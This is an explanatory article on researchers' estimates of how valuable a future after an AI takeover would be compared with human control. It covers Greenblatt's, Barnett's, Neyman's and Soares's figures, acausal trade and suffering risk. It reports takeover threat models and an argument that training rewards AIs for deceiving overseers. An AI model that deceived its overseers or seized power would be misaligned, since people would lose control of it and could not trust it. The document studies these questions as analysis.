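# Published estimates of how valuable an unaligned-AI future would be, compared with an aligned one

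## What the estimates compare and how value is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day become capable enough to take control of civilization from humans. A few philosophers and several alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have estimated how good the future would be after such a takeover, compared with a future that humans control. Their estimates range from below zero, meaning worse than nothing, to about equal. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, has guessed that the future after a takeover would have 10 to 30 percent of the value of a human-controlled one. Some also think that a takeover by AI could be better than a takeover by a single person. Most of the figures are quick personal judgments, many from forum comments, and no observation available today could confirm or refute them.

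The estimates matter for practical choices, because someone who thinks an unaligned-AI future would be nearly as good as an aligned one has much less reason to work on preventing it for the sake of the long-term future. They are also easy to misread, because two people can both write "10 percent" and mean quite different things.

### The futures under comparison

Aligned AI tries to do what the people it acts for want, even if what they want is immoral, so an AI that loyally serves a dictator is aligned. Unaligned (or misaligned) AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and those goals could be good or bad. The standard example is a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, but an AI that was meant to be an obedient sales assistant and came to care about curing animal diseases instead would also be unaligned. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, adds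 that even a civilization of paperclip makers might be conscious and take satisfaction in the work. Any estimate of how good an unaligned-AI future would be therefore depends on a guess about what kind of unaligned AI would emerge.

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain most power by illegitimate means, against their makers' intentions. Human control means that humans, or successors they deliberately chose, steer the future. A human-controlled future might contain few biological humans, if people decided to hand control to minds they had carefully designed.

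An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a guess that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive in expectation and have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction.

### Why distant galaxies dominate the sum

Even the death of half of humanity has little effect on most of the published estimates, because the cosmic endowment is so large. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

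The expansion of space limits how much of the universe people on Earth could ever influence. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls this part the affectable universe and distinguishes it from the larger region they can see. About 95 percent of the galaxies now visible are permanently out of reach. That leaves some 20 billion galaxies, the figure Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill use in *No Easy Eutopia*, an August 2025 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Star counts vary more. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives about 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, while Moorhouse and MacAskill use 10²². This difference matters little for the estimates of value, which are ratios between two uses of the same resources.

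*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people even a small part of this stock could support. It considers the Virgo Supercluster, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. Computers around each star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ or fewer, so the region could support about 10³⁸ human lives per century. A more cautious version, for readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, or 10²³ in total. The eight billion people alive today are less than one part in ten trillion of that.

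Bostrom's reasoning assumes that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are also doing well or because it comes later, though he allows some slack in both assumptions. People who accept something like these assumptions, and therefore give most weight to the very long run, are usually called longtermists. Most people who have published estimates reason this way. They can consider a takeover that killed four billion people horrific and still find that it has a negligible effect on the total value they calculate.

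An asteroid that sterilized the Earth would leave the resources of space unused, at least by anyone from Earth. By contrast, MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that an AI that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization of its own. If so, those resources would be used whether or not the AI was aligned, and the estimate depends on what an unaligned AI would do with them.

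Modest differences in taste could greatly reduce value at that scale. One reader who replied to Barnett's essay imagined two agents who each try to create good experiences, but with different ideas of what is good. The reader guessed that one agent could easily judge the other's creations to be worth 100 times less per unit of computation than its own. If that is right, an AI that sincerely wanted a happy universe might still create one that a given human would value 99 percent less than a universe built on their own idea of good.

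### What "a tenth as good" means

Futures have no natural unit of goodness, so a statement like "a tenth as good" needs a definition. Moorhouse and MacAskill define such comparisons using gambles, so that one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the worse one.

Suppose Ana wants to know how much she values a future after an AI takeover compared with one under human control. She compares a guaranteed takeover with a gamble that has a 50 percent chance of human control and a 50 percent chance that humanity soon dies out and nothing of value replaces it. She prefers the gamble, so she values human control more than twice as much as a takeover. She still prefers the gamble when the chance of human control is 20 percent, so she values human control more than five times as much. At 5 percent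 she prefers the takeover, and at 10 percent she is indifferent. If human control is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble at 10 percent is worth 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.10, so the takeover is also worth 0.10. This is Ana's retained fraction, the value of the unaligned future divided by the value of the future she counts as 100 percent.

The retained fraction affects how much reducing takeover risk is worth relative to reducing extinction risk. By Ana's estimate, extinction would lose the whole value of human control and takeover would lose nine tenths of it, so cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 90 percent as much to her as cutting extinction risk by one point. For Ben, whose retained fraction is 0.9, the same cut in takeover risk is worth only 10 percent as much as a one-point cut in extinction risk.

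The method rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which applies to anyone whose ranking of gambles meets four conditions. The person can compare any two prospects, and the ranking never runs in a circle. If one prospect ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two prospects never reverses their order. Anyone who meets these conditions has a numerical scale of value. Two points on the scale can be set freely, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and the "best feasible future", which they define as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1.

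Some people think certain futures can't be compared, so they fail the first condition and have no retained fraction to report. Moorhouse and MacAskill set these views aside without calling them unreasonable. That is fair for their purposes, but it means the method leaves out people who think the whole exercise is misconceived.

The gamble is also about which prospect to hope for, not about what anyone should do. Ana can think the coin toss is the better prospect and still think it would be very wrong to toss the coin on everyone's behalf.

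Measuring a value below zero requires a slightly different gamble, because a probability can't be negative. Suppose Carla thinks a certain AI future is worse than extinction. She looks for a gamble between that future and human control that she finds as good as extinction. If that gamble has an 80 percent chance of the AI future and a 20 percent chance of human control, she values the AI future at −0.25, since 0.8 × (−0.25) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.

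The forum commenters rarely describe such a gamble, but their percentages make sense as answers to one, and it is hard to see what else "30 percent as valuable" could mean.

### Four choices behind every fraction

Written out in full, the retained fraction is

(value of the AI future − value of the zero point) ÷ (value of the benchmark − value of the zero point).

An estimate of an unaligned-AI future's value depends on the benchmark it is compared with, what counts as zero value, which AI is in charge, and the moral view used to score the outcome. Published estimates often don't state all of these.

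**The benchmark** is the future that counts as 100 percent. It is often the future under human control, but a judge may instead use a personal ideal or the best feasible future. Say Dev expects human control to achieve 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future, and an AI takeover to achieve 2 percent. Dev can truthfully report the value of the takeover as 2 percent of the best feasible future or as a fifth of the future under human control. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says that less than 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future is close to what he expects even if humanity avoids catastrophe. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future with a tiny score as barren or neutral. Our own world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, and it would still be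 a wonderful place to live.

**The zero point** is the outcome counted as worth nothing. An empty universe and human extinction may be different zero points. MacAskill thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would eventually rebuild civilization if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos, if nothing on Earth did, at around 50 percent. The future could therefore have considerable value even if humans went extinct.

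The fraction of value an AI future retains depends on the zero point. Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, human extinction 25 (because someone else may come along), the AI future 40 and human control 100. The AI future retains 40 percent measured from the empty universe, but (40 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 20 percent, measured from human extinction. If the AI future is worth only 20, it retains 20 percent on the first scale and about −7 percent on the second. Someone who calls AI takeover "worse than extinction" may therefore still think it much better than an empty universe.

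Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as an outcome in which humans die out and no morally valuable successor replaces them. In his introduction to the series that includes their essay, MacAskill groups misaligned takeover with extinction among "roughly zero-value" futures. That grouping depends on a judgment about what the AIs would do, not on the definition, and other people judge differently.

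An estimate's **condition** is the kind of AI it assumes is in charge. Barnett writes about unaligned AIs in general, meaning systems that do not share human preferences. Other estimates cover only AIs that seized power, a narrower and probably worse group. Suppose that 60 out of 100 possible unaligned AIs have slightly odd goals, respect the law and never attempt a coup, and that they would run a future worth 50 percent of human control if people later gave them power. The other 40 would take over by deceit and run a future worth 10 percent. The average is 34 percent over all the unaligned AIs and 10 percent over those that take over, so two people who agreed on every detail could publish figures more than three times apart. How much it matters in reality whether an estimate covers only AIs that seize power depends on the kinds of AI that training produces, and on how closely willingness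 to seize power goes along with other bad traits.

The estimate also depends on the judge's **moral view**. Suppose an AI takes over but leaves the solar system to humanity, where a hundred billion people at a time live free and happy lives, and fills all the other reachable stars with something worthless. For a judge who thinks value grows in proportion to resources, this future keeps one star's worth of value out of 10²², which is practically nothing. A judge who thinks value levels off, so that a hundred billion good lives already achieve most of what matters, might say it keeps 80 percent. Moorhouse and MacAskill use that figure to illustrate how such a view could rate a "common-sense utopia" of this size.

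Barnett judges the same unaligned AIs by three moral views, and his estimate of the value of alignment work depends on the view. Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it. A happy AI then counts as much as a happy human, so he finds the value of alignment work very uncertain and plausibly about neutral. He finds the work clearly worth doing if the goal is the survival of the human species. He reaches the same conclusion if the goal is to benefit the people who exist now, because AIs that share human preferences would probably keep those people alive and make their lives better.

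Many of the people who publish estimates hold none of these views in pure form. The reader who replied to Barnett disowned any simplified total utilitarianism and cared about "what preferences I would endorse on reflection." Philosophers call these idealized values, meaning what a person would want after learning more and reflecting at length. This reader expected thoughtful humans to converge on similar values to a substantial extent, and AIs to do so notably less. Much of the case for human control depends on that expectation, and without it the fraction can change a lot. A judge with very unusual ideals, who expects humans and AIs alike to waste 99 percent of the endowment, would score both futures at 1 percent of the ideal and so estimate that an AI takeover retains all the value of human control.

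## Fractions stated by individual researchers

Greenblatt's guess of 10 to 30 percent comes from a comment he wrote on 23 December 2023 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Eight days earlier, in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Barnett (2023) had asked the forum for the best written case that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential.) Barnett disagreed with most effective altruists about the risk from AI and wanted something specific to argue against. His disagreements included how bad it would be, from a utilitarian point of view, for humans to lose power, and whether AIs would have alien values unless people made extraordinary efforts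 to prevent it.

Barnett also suspected that many effective altruists would let 90 percent of humanity die, of old age for instance, if that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. He thought anyone who accepted this trade would be valuing the idea of the human species far above actual human lives.

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which mostly studies how to reduce the risk of AI takeover. He answered that his view didn't depend on the idea of the human species at all, and that he cares about what happens to the resources of the far future. He thinks a takeover is unlikely to cause extinction, and that extinction wouldn't make a takeover much worse. He also said he might be happier to hand the universe to aliens than to AIs. When Barnett kept pressing the point about species, Greenblatt put numbers on it.

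### Why Greenblatt rates AIs below aliens

Greenblatt guessed that a universe controlled by aliens would be 50 to 90 percent as valuable as one controlled by humans, and that one controlled by AIs that had taken over would be 10 to 30 percent as valuable. He would also be pretty happy to hand control to dogs if a reasonable process first made them as intelligent as humans and kept what makes them dogs.

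In Greenblatt's ideal future, people would probably spend almost none of the resources on running literal humans, because they would find better uses, such as beings with far better experiences than ours or beings that need far fewer resources to run. He would let everyone live as long as they wanted and reserve something for ordinary human civilization, and he thought a trillionth of the resources would easily be enough. That would be ten billion stars, using Moorhouse and MacAskill's count of 10²² reachable stars.

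Greenblatt's figure for AIs is low partly because he counts only AIs that succeed in taking over. Developers will try to train AIs that don't take over, so if an AI does so anyway, its training probably failed, and the same failure probably gave it other values its developers would dislike. For example, if half of 1,000 AIs had decent values, and 5 percent of those took over compared with 45 percent of the AIs with bad values, then 25 AIs with decent values and 225 with bad values would take over. Only one in ten of the AIs that took over would have decent values. Greenblatt expected to feel better about smart AIs with long-term goals that did not take over, either because they weren't quite capable enough or for some more complicated reason.

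Greenblatt also worried about what training rewards. Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text. The AIs of 2023 had learned from up to 100 trillion tokens, which Greenblatt equated to about 3 million years of experience by counting each token as one second. He asked Barnett to imagine future AIs with the equivalent of 100 million years of such training, much of it on low-quality web text and generated data. Developers would then select aggressively for AIs that get good results. Because an AI can often get results that look good by tricking its human overseers, this selection would favor careful trickery and, more generally, the ruthless pursuit of reward.

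Greenblatt considered this scenario somewhat worse than the typical one he expected. He thought developers could change the training in ways that would predictably improve an AI's motives. But he thought it would be better still for humans to keep control, have AIs do a huge amount of research or philosophy, and decide what to do with the future once they had more options. He felt notably better about leaving decisions to the current power structures of the Western world and the AI labs than trusting whatever motives training happened to produce.

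Greenblatt valued an alien future more than an AI one because aliens' position is somewhat like ours. A species that evolved, built a civilization and faces the same choices as humanity could also wonder whether to hand the universe to us, and someone who knows nothing else about it has little reason to think it would do worse than we would. Greenblatt thought we should be roughly fine with swapping places. He also gave less weight to those of his own values that seem to depend most on accidents of evolution, so it matters less to him if aliens lack them. He said both intuitions apply less well to AIs. He discounted the value of an alien future by 10 to 50 percent, mainly because nobody knows what aliens would tend to value, and some might be sadistic or lack empathy.

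### Barnett's reply about human data

Barnett called Greenblatt's preference for aliens over AIs pretty bizarre. He argued that AIs learn from human data and that people will presumably care a lot about aligning them, at least at first, while aliens have no comparable reason to end up with values like ours. He compared the preference to choosing aliens over our own genetically engineered descendants, and pointed out that aliens might also build AIs and re-engineer themselves. Greenblatt answered that he would be pretty happy to hand over control to engineered descendants if it happened slowly. Existing humans would think for as long as it helped about which slightly smarter beings to defer to, those beings would do the same, and so on.

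Barnett also doubted that a takeover would be strong evidence that training had failed. His doubt implies that AIs with decent values might seize power nearly as often as other AIs. In the example above, if they seized power 30 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, then 40 percent of the AIs that took over would have decent values.

Barnett and Greenblatt differed partly over what counts as a "takeover." Barnett asked whether Europe had taken over the world during the age of imperialism, or whether politicians as a class have taken it over now. Depending on the definition, he thought an AI takeover was either almost inevitable and not inherently bad, or bad but not very likely. Greenblatt meant an illegitimate seizure of power, such as a coup by AIs acting on their own, which he gave about a 25 percent chance. If AIs gradually and lawfully came to run most things, Barnett might still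 call it a takeover, but Greenblatt's estimate of 10 to 30 percent would not apply.

Barnett argued that AI training is not unusual in rewarding deception, since evolution, culture and individual experience do too. People asked what they would do as world dictator, for example, often give a different answer from what they would really do. He also expected developers to anticipate, test for and get around the worst kinds of AI deception. Greenblatt didn't strongly disagree with either point, but considered the ruthless pursuit of reward most important. Barnett was skeptical of the strong version of that idea, and noted that humans can be pretty ruthless about survival and status, as aliens probably would be.

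Their exchange about an imaginary copy of Barnett comes closest to showing where they differ. Barnett said he might identify more strongly with a language model that had learned from his personal data to behave like him than with the human species, and that it wouldn't obviously be bad to give such a copy power even at humans' expense. Greenblatt thought "identify" was the wrong word, and that the question was what the copy would do with the resources of the future. But he was somewhat sympathetic to the idea that it would do basically reasonable things with them, and he was fairly optimistic about AIs that purely imitate humans. So he accepts that an AI can pick up human values from human data, but he worries about the later training, in which developers reward AIs for results. Developers have relied much more heavily on such training since 2023, which by Greenblatt's reasoning is a reason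 to expect less value from a future those AIs control.

Barnett's objection therefore seems stronger against a low fraction for unaligned AIs in general than against a low fraction for AIs that stage a coup.

Greenblatt also referred Barnett to *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that Greenblatt considered the best work on the subject. Christiano thinks many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants because they picture AIs as children. He thinks it is just as accurate to picture them as corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing something like profit, though he calls neither comparison remotely accurate. Barnett had already read the essay and thought it supported his view, since Christiano argues that unaligned AIs might be morally valuable even if we would prefer aligned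 ones. Greenblatt also agreed with almost all of it.

### Barnett's figures and the cost of delay

By 24 December Greenblatt suspected that the two of them had been talking past each other. He pointed out that 10 to 30 percent of the value is still a lot of value, and asked Barnett to say exactly how much he thought would be left. Barnett answered with four figures, adding that he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers:

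| | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned AI | 15% | 25% |

Barnett's 15 percent falls inside Greenblatt's range partly by coincidence, because the two use different benchmarks. Barnett compares against aligned AI built tomorrow and gives a lot of weight to the people alive now, who would gain from it. Greenblatt compares against human control of the cosmic endowment, a total that the people alive now barely affect. Barnett's estimate also covers unaligned AIs whether or not they stage a coup.

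Barnett put aligned AI in a century at 50 percent because he doesn't value humanity as a species as much as he values the people who exist now, something like our current communities, relationships and values, and the existence of sentient beings with good lives. Much of that, he said, will be gone after 100 years. He gave this reason after a commenter with the username frib asked whether he was including the chance that humanity would go extinct before 2123. Frib pointed out that someone who adds up welfare across the cosmic endowment would put the figure very close to 100 percent, since a century is tiny compared with the billions of years for which the stars will burn.

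He didn't explain why he rated unaligned AI higher if it came in 100 years than if it came tomorrow, but his values suggest a reason. An unaligned AI built tomorrow could cut short or spoil the lives of people alive today, but nearly all of them would have lived out their lives before one built in 2123 arrived.

These figures strongly affect the case for pausing AI development, the question the two had started with. Greenblatt thought that strong longtermists would want to keep delaying advanced AI until another year of delay reduced the chance of disaster by only about 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. Barnett said his own threshold would be higher. A rough estimate from his four figures is 0.6 percentage points, or 6 to 60 times Greenblatt's threshold. This assumes that the value of aligned AI falls steadily from 100 to 50 over the century, so each year of delay loses half a point. Getting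 unaligned AI tomorrow instead of aligned AI loses 85 points, so a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the chance of unaligned AI by at least 0.5 ÷ 85, or about 0.6 percentage points.

Greenblatt had estimated a threshold of about one percentage point a year for people who care only about humans alive now and think that extra comfort and extra centuries of life bring less and less benefit. Barnett's figures give a similar threshold, even though he also cares about future minds of other kinds. They also imply that he would accept a century of delay to guarantee alignment only if the chance of unaligned AI tomorrow were above about 59 percent, where 100 − 85 × 0.59 comes to about 50.

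Greenblatt said he had spent maybe one person-day on the question behind his estimate. He guessed that the people whose judgment he would defer to had spent fewer than three full-time years on it between them, which he found notable given its importance to longtermists. He said that with more thought he might even decide that giving AIs slightly more sensible values does more good than preventing a takeover.

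### "Rounds to zero"

In 2024 Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, also wrote in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, that he thought people in his field, himself included, had not thought enough about whether a world with aligned AI would be better by their values than one with unaligned AI. He asked whether a misaligned AI would create a world that "rounds to zero" or one that still has substantial value. He also asked how much people's hopes for aligned AI depended on whoever controlled it sharing their idealized values. So many readers voted to disagree that he wrote a follow-up asking what they disagreed with.

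Greenblatt compared outcomes with a future under his own control. He guessed that his idealized values are pretty similar to those of many other humans, especially those who care about using vast amounts of computation. Leaving trade aside, he thought putting humans in general in control instead of himself "only loses like 1/3 of the value." He expected to like the AIs' values less, even after the AIs had reflected on them, "such that it's more like 1/9 of the value." He called the numbers "incredibly unconfident."

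Greenblatt's 1/9 must be the share of value that AI control keeps, because if both fractions were losses, AI control would lose less than human control, which is the opposite of his point. The 1/3 is less clear. Read literally, it is the share that human control loses, so human control keeps two thirds of the value and AI control is worth a sixth as much. If he meant that human control keeps only a third, AI control is worth a third as much. The literal reading is the better guess, because "only" suits a modest loss and because a sixth falls within the 10 to 30 percent he had given a few months earlier, while a third is just outside it.

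Greenblatt's optimism about human control also rests on a guess that people would spend more than half of the computing resources of distant galaxies on whatever careful and altruistic reflection recommended. He argued that it's natural for humans to reflect and grow smarter, and that people who don't reflect in this way probably don't care about using resources on that scale. He added that very wealthy people already give a reasonable share of their money to altruistic causes. Much of the rest goes to positional goods, which people want because others have less of them, and these seem unlikely to use up galaxies, though they could if owning galaxies became a mark of status. Greenblatt steeply discounts resources that anyone, human or AI, uses without this kind of reflection.

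The welfare of working AIs hardly affects his estimate. He expects the minds that do the future's labor to account for a tiny fraction of its good and bad, so he cares about their treatment mostly as a matter of moral duty. He thinks they would probably fare worse under misaligned AI than under humans.

### Acausal trade and aliens

Greenblatt thought that perhaps half of the value of a future under misaligned AI would come from the AI's own choices and half from acausal trade. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Suppose an AI here cares only about paperclips, and a civilization far beyond its reach cares about happy minds wherever they exist. The AI reasons that the civilization would make some paperclips if it expected AIs like this one to make some happy minds in return, and the civilization reasons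 the same way about the AI. If each can predict the other well enough, both do their part, and our region of the universe ends up with some happy minds that the AI does not value for their own sake.

This kind of trade works only if there are suitable civilizations elsewhere and it makes sense to choose an action because of what the choice implies about someone who will never observe it. Many people doubt at least one of these conditions, and they would count only the half of the value that comes from the AI's own choices. The 1/9 estimate already excludes trade. Including trade would make the AI future worth up to about twice as much, depending on how much trade also added to the benchmark.

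In reply to Neyman's question about zero, Greenblatt ranked misaligned AI control considerably above a universe in which nobody ever makes heavy use of other galaxies' resources. He ranked it probably somewhat below a universe in which no spacefaring civilization ever comes from Earth, because aliens might then use those resources.

Greenblatt's 2023 figures lead to much the same ranking. He valued alien control of the universe at 50 to 90 percent of human control, and control by AIs that take over at 10 to 30 percent. MacAskill guesses that if nobody from Earth settles our part of the cosmos, there is an even chance that aliens eventually will. On that guess, a future in which Earth settles nothing is worth, on average, 25 to 45 percent of human control. For Greenblatt, an AI takeover is therefore probably worse than Earth never producing a spacefaring civilization.

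Other people who answered Neyman took quite different positions. One expected an unaligned AI to become obsessed with some strange pattern that happened to satisfy its goals and to fill the universe with it, leaving few minds of any kind, so the future would be worth close to zero. Another expected a future that was not optimized for their values to still have value, but refused to add the good and the bad together because they thought suffering and joy don't cancel out. That view gives no single total from which to calculate a fraction.

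### The case for a negative value

A commenter, probably Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer on decision theory, asked Greenblatt why he thought either half of the AI future's value was positive. The commenter had been arguing for some time that both could well be negative, and noted that AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had made the same point in 2018. The commenter was very uncertain but guessed that a universe under misaligned AI has negative expected value, partly because they gave some weight to suffering-focused ethics, which prioritizes preventing suffering.

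Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that severe suffering on an astronomical scale is a risk comparable in severity and probability to human extinction. An AI that didn't value avoiding suffering might run huge numbers of subprograms that suffer, because they were useful for some task. Human control wouldn't fully protect against this, because an AI that loyally served people who cared only about humans might do the same.

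Greenblatt saw no strong argument for expecting the AI's own goals to lead to extreme harm. He mostly expected the AI to create approximately no value, with some chance of some value. He thought that suffering caused as a side effect would probably be far less bad, per unit of computation, than the best use of that computation would be good. But he guessed that deliberately creating the worst possible experiences might be about five times as bad as the best use is good.

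These guesses allow a rough check on whether the estimated value is positive or negative. Suppose the AI's own choices are worth 1/9 of the best use of the resources, or about 11 percent, before subtracting any deliberate suffering. If the worst use is five times as bad as the best use is good, devoting a little over 2 percent of the resources to the worst possible suffering would cancel out that value, since 0.022 × 5 = 0.11. For someone who thinks the worst use is 50 times as bad, about 0.2 percent would be enough. A small difference in what the AI does, or a large but not unusual difference in moral outlook, can therefore turn a positive estimate into a negative one.

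The critic was also less optimistic than Greenblatt about threats. Agents that can predict each other well enough to trade can also threaten each other, for example by committing to create something the other side hates unless it gives way. Each side has a reason to commit first, as in a game of chicken, where a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Writers on the subject call this a commitment race, and a side that hurries could make a terrible commitment.

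Greenblatt expected threats to destroy less value than trade creates, because carrying out a threat wastes resources. He also thought a civilization could probably stay out of commitment races in practice by making one simple commitment, though he admitted it wasn't obvious this would work. Once the civilization understood what a reasonable way of making commitments would have been, it would act as though it had followed that way all along.

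The critic also worried that an unaligned AI would compete with better civilizations. There may be AIs elsewhere that others could manipulate by acausal means, and an unaligned AI would compete with us, and with anyone else whose values we like, to manipulate them. Our universe may also be small compared with everything else that exists, so a civilization from Earth might do most of its good or harm by influencing other places. An aligned civilization would probably influence those places for the better and an unaligned AI for the worse. That difference could outweigh any good the AI did here as its side of a trade.

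Greenblatt called the worry about rivalry reasonable but thought the stakes were limited. He considered it unlikely that extortion affects more than 5 percent of usable resources, weighted by how much we care about them, and guessed that gains from trade might be worth 10 percent of the value of our universe. He thought the two percentages could be compared directly as long as our universe wasn't especially suited to either extortion or trade. A trade gain of about 10 percent is also close to the 1/9 he gave to the AI's own choices, which would make the two halves of his estimate about equal.

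Greenblatt didn't accept the argument that our influence on civilizations elsewhere matters more than what we do locally because our universe is small. Those civilizations should care about what happens here roughly in proportion to how much of reality is here, so being small reduces our influence on them along with the value we can create directly. Influence could still matter more because civilizations may care about very different universes, which would give them a lot to gain by trading. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that most of the value or disvalue does come from acausal trade. But he was "wildly uncertain" about his estimates of 10 percent for trade and 5 percent for extortion, which are too close together, given that uncertainty, to show that the total is positive.

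### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Neither Greenblatt nor Barnett appears to have published a new fraction for AI control in 2025 or 2026. Greenblatt did give a new figure for human control, much lower than his earlier one. He and his Redwood colleague Buck Shlegeris recorded *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* in about the middle of 2025 and released it five months later.

Greenblatt set zero at a "paperclipper," an AI that maximizes some arbitrary thing he doesn't care about. He defined the best possible outcome as the one he would choose if he thought very hard about everything and deferred to whatever body seemed most reasonable for deciding what should happen. He then considered a future in which humans stay in control and remain basically sane, and in which countries at least as democratic as France is now control the vast majority of cosmic resources. He guessed that this future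 would get only 10 or 20 percent of the way from zero to the best outcome. He attributed most of the loss to people not thinking very hard about how to use the resources, and some to disagreements that remain even after people have improved how they reason and make decisions.

This looks like a sharp drop from the two thirds of 2024, measured against a similar ideal. Greenblatt remembered a smaller change, saying that his earlier views hadn't been very precise but that he might have given numbers not wildly different from the new ones. That is some evidence for the other reading of his 2024 comment, in which human control keeps only a third. He may also have changed how he counts trade. In 2024 he set it aside, while in the podcast the zero point was the value of the paperclipper future, which already included some gains from trade.

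Greenblatt's 2024 estimate of 1/9 for AI control isn't directly comparable with his 2025 estimate of 10 to 20 percent for human control, so the similar figures don't mean he now thinks an AI takeover would be about as good as a democratic future. Whatever made him more pessimistic about human control may have lowered his estimate for AI control too, and a takeover by a paperclipper is worth nothing on the 2025 scale by definition. He also thinks an outcome can be worse than a paperclipper. He estimates that about one part in 200 of all the resources that anyone ends up using, here and in other universes, goes to optimized suffering. If the worst use of resources is five times as bad as the best use is good, as he guessed in 2024, this suffering would cancel out 2.5 percent of the value of the best possible outcome.

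In the podcast, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 35 percent, up from 25 percent in 2023. He put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong at about 50 percent, including AI takeovers and power grabs by people who do very bad things with the world. He left out takeovers by AIs that turned out to be reasonable, so he still thinks some takeovers could end fairly well.

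A low value for human control changes what seems worth working on. Greenblatt compared two hypothetical worlds. One has a 5 percent chance of AI takeover and gets 10 percent of the best possible value if humans stay in control, for an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 percent. The other has an 80 percent chance of takeover but gets 50 percent of the value if humans stay in control, for an expected value of 0.2 × 50 = 10 percent. The riskier world is slightly better on these numbers, although Greenblatt thought it would be an awful trade to make. He also gave no value to worlds in which AI takes over, and any positive value there would favor the riskier world even more.

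Neyman does a similar calculation in a later post, which dates from August 2025 or later because it includes a graphic from Forethought's *Better Futures* series. He puts the chance of no AI takeover at 75 percent and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at 20 percent, which gives a 15 percent chance of an extremely good future. He thinks most of the future's value lies in these extremely good cases. The calculation leaves out futures after an AI takeover, so he in effect treats them as worth roughly zero, although he doesn't state a fraction. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to the chance of an extremely good future, while raising the chance that things go extremely well without a takeover by one point adds 0.75 points. With a 90 percent chance of takeover, the gains would be 0.2 and 0.1 points, and preventing a takeover would be the better use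 of the same effort.

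## A probability distribution over outcomes

Greenblatt and Barnett each gave a single figure for the value of a future run by AI. In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares instead gave odds for seven kinds of outcome. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to kill everyone. His colleague Rob Bensinger expanded an early draft of the essay, devised many of its categories and asked Soares for the odds.

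Soares wrote partly for readers who thought he opposed superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every kind of thinking. He thinks a great future needs superintelligence and would contain minds that look very strange to us, and he hopes our descendants will have values that baffle us. He rates an AI-run future low because he expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone and then do something boring with the universe. His low rating, like Greenblatt's, doesn't come from attachment to the human species.

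### Seven outcomes and four scenarios

Each outcome describes what happens to the space that a civilization from Earth could reach before cosmic expansion or the defended border of an alien civilization stopped it.

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future achieves at least 95 percent of its potential value. |
| Weak Utopia | The future falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling reachable space with splendid civilizations of ordinary human minds, whose people lead safer and more fulfilling lives than ours. |
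| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling reachable space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience. |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience. |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than empty space, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia. |
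| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows. |

Empty space is therefore the zero point, and the best achievable future is the benchmark.

Soares gave odds for these outcomes in four scenarios. In the first, humans solve every problem in aligning a superintelligence with what we would ideally want. In the second, humans never build advanced AI or radically improve their own minds. Soares finds this so unlikely that he explains it by imagining that we live in a simulation whose operators keep stopping us. In the third, a randomly chosen alien species that has aligned its own superintelligence arrives tomorrow and remakes reachable space to suit its goals. In the fourth, humans deploy a superintelligence that isn't aligned with what we would ideally want.

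Soares called the numbers rough and unstable and expected to find inconsistencies if he thought about them longer. His odds convert to the percentages below, where "~0" means more than zero but less than 0.5 percent.

| | Humans with aligned superintelligence | Humans without superintelligence | Random alien species | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | ~100% | 3% | 1% | ~0 |
| Weak Utopia | ~0 | 15% | 1% | ~0 |
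| Pretty Good | ~0 | 21% | 43% | ~0 |
| Conscious Meh | ~0 | 15% | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious Meh | ~0 | 42% | 27% | 90% |
| Weak Dystopia | ~0 | 3% | 5% | ~0 |
| Strong Dystopia | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

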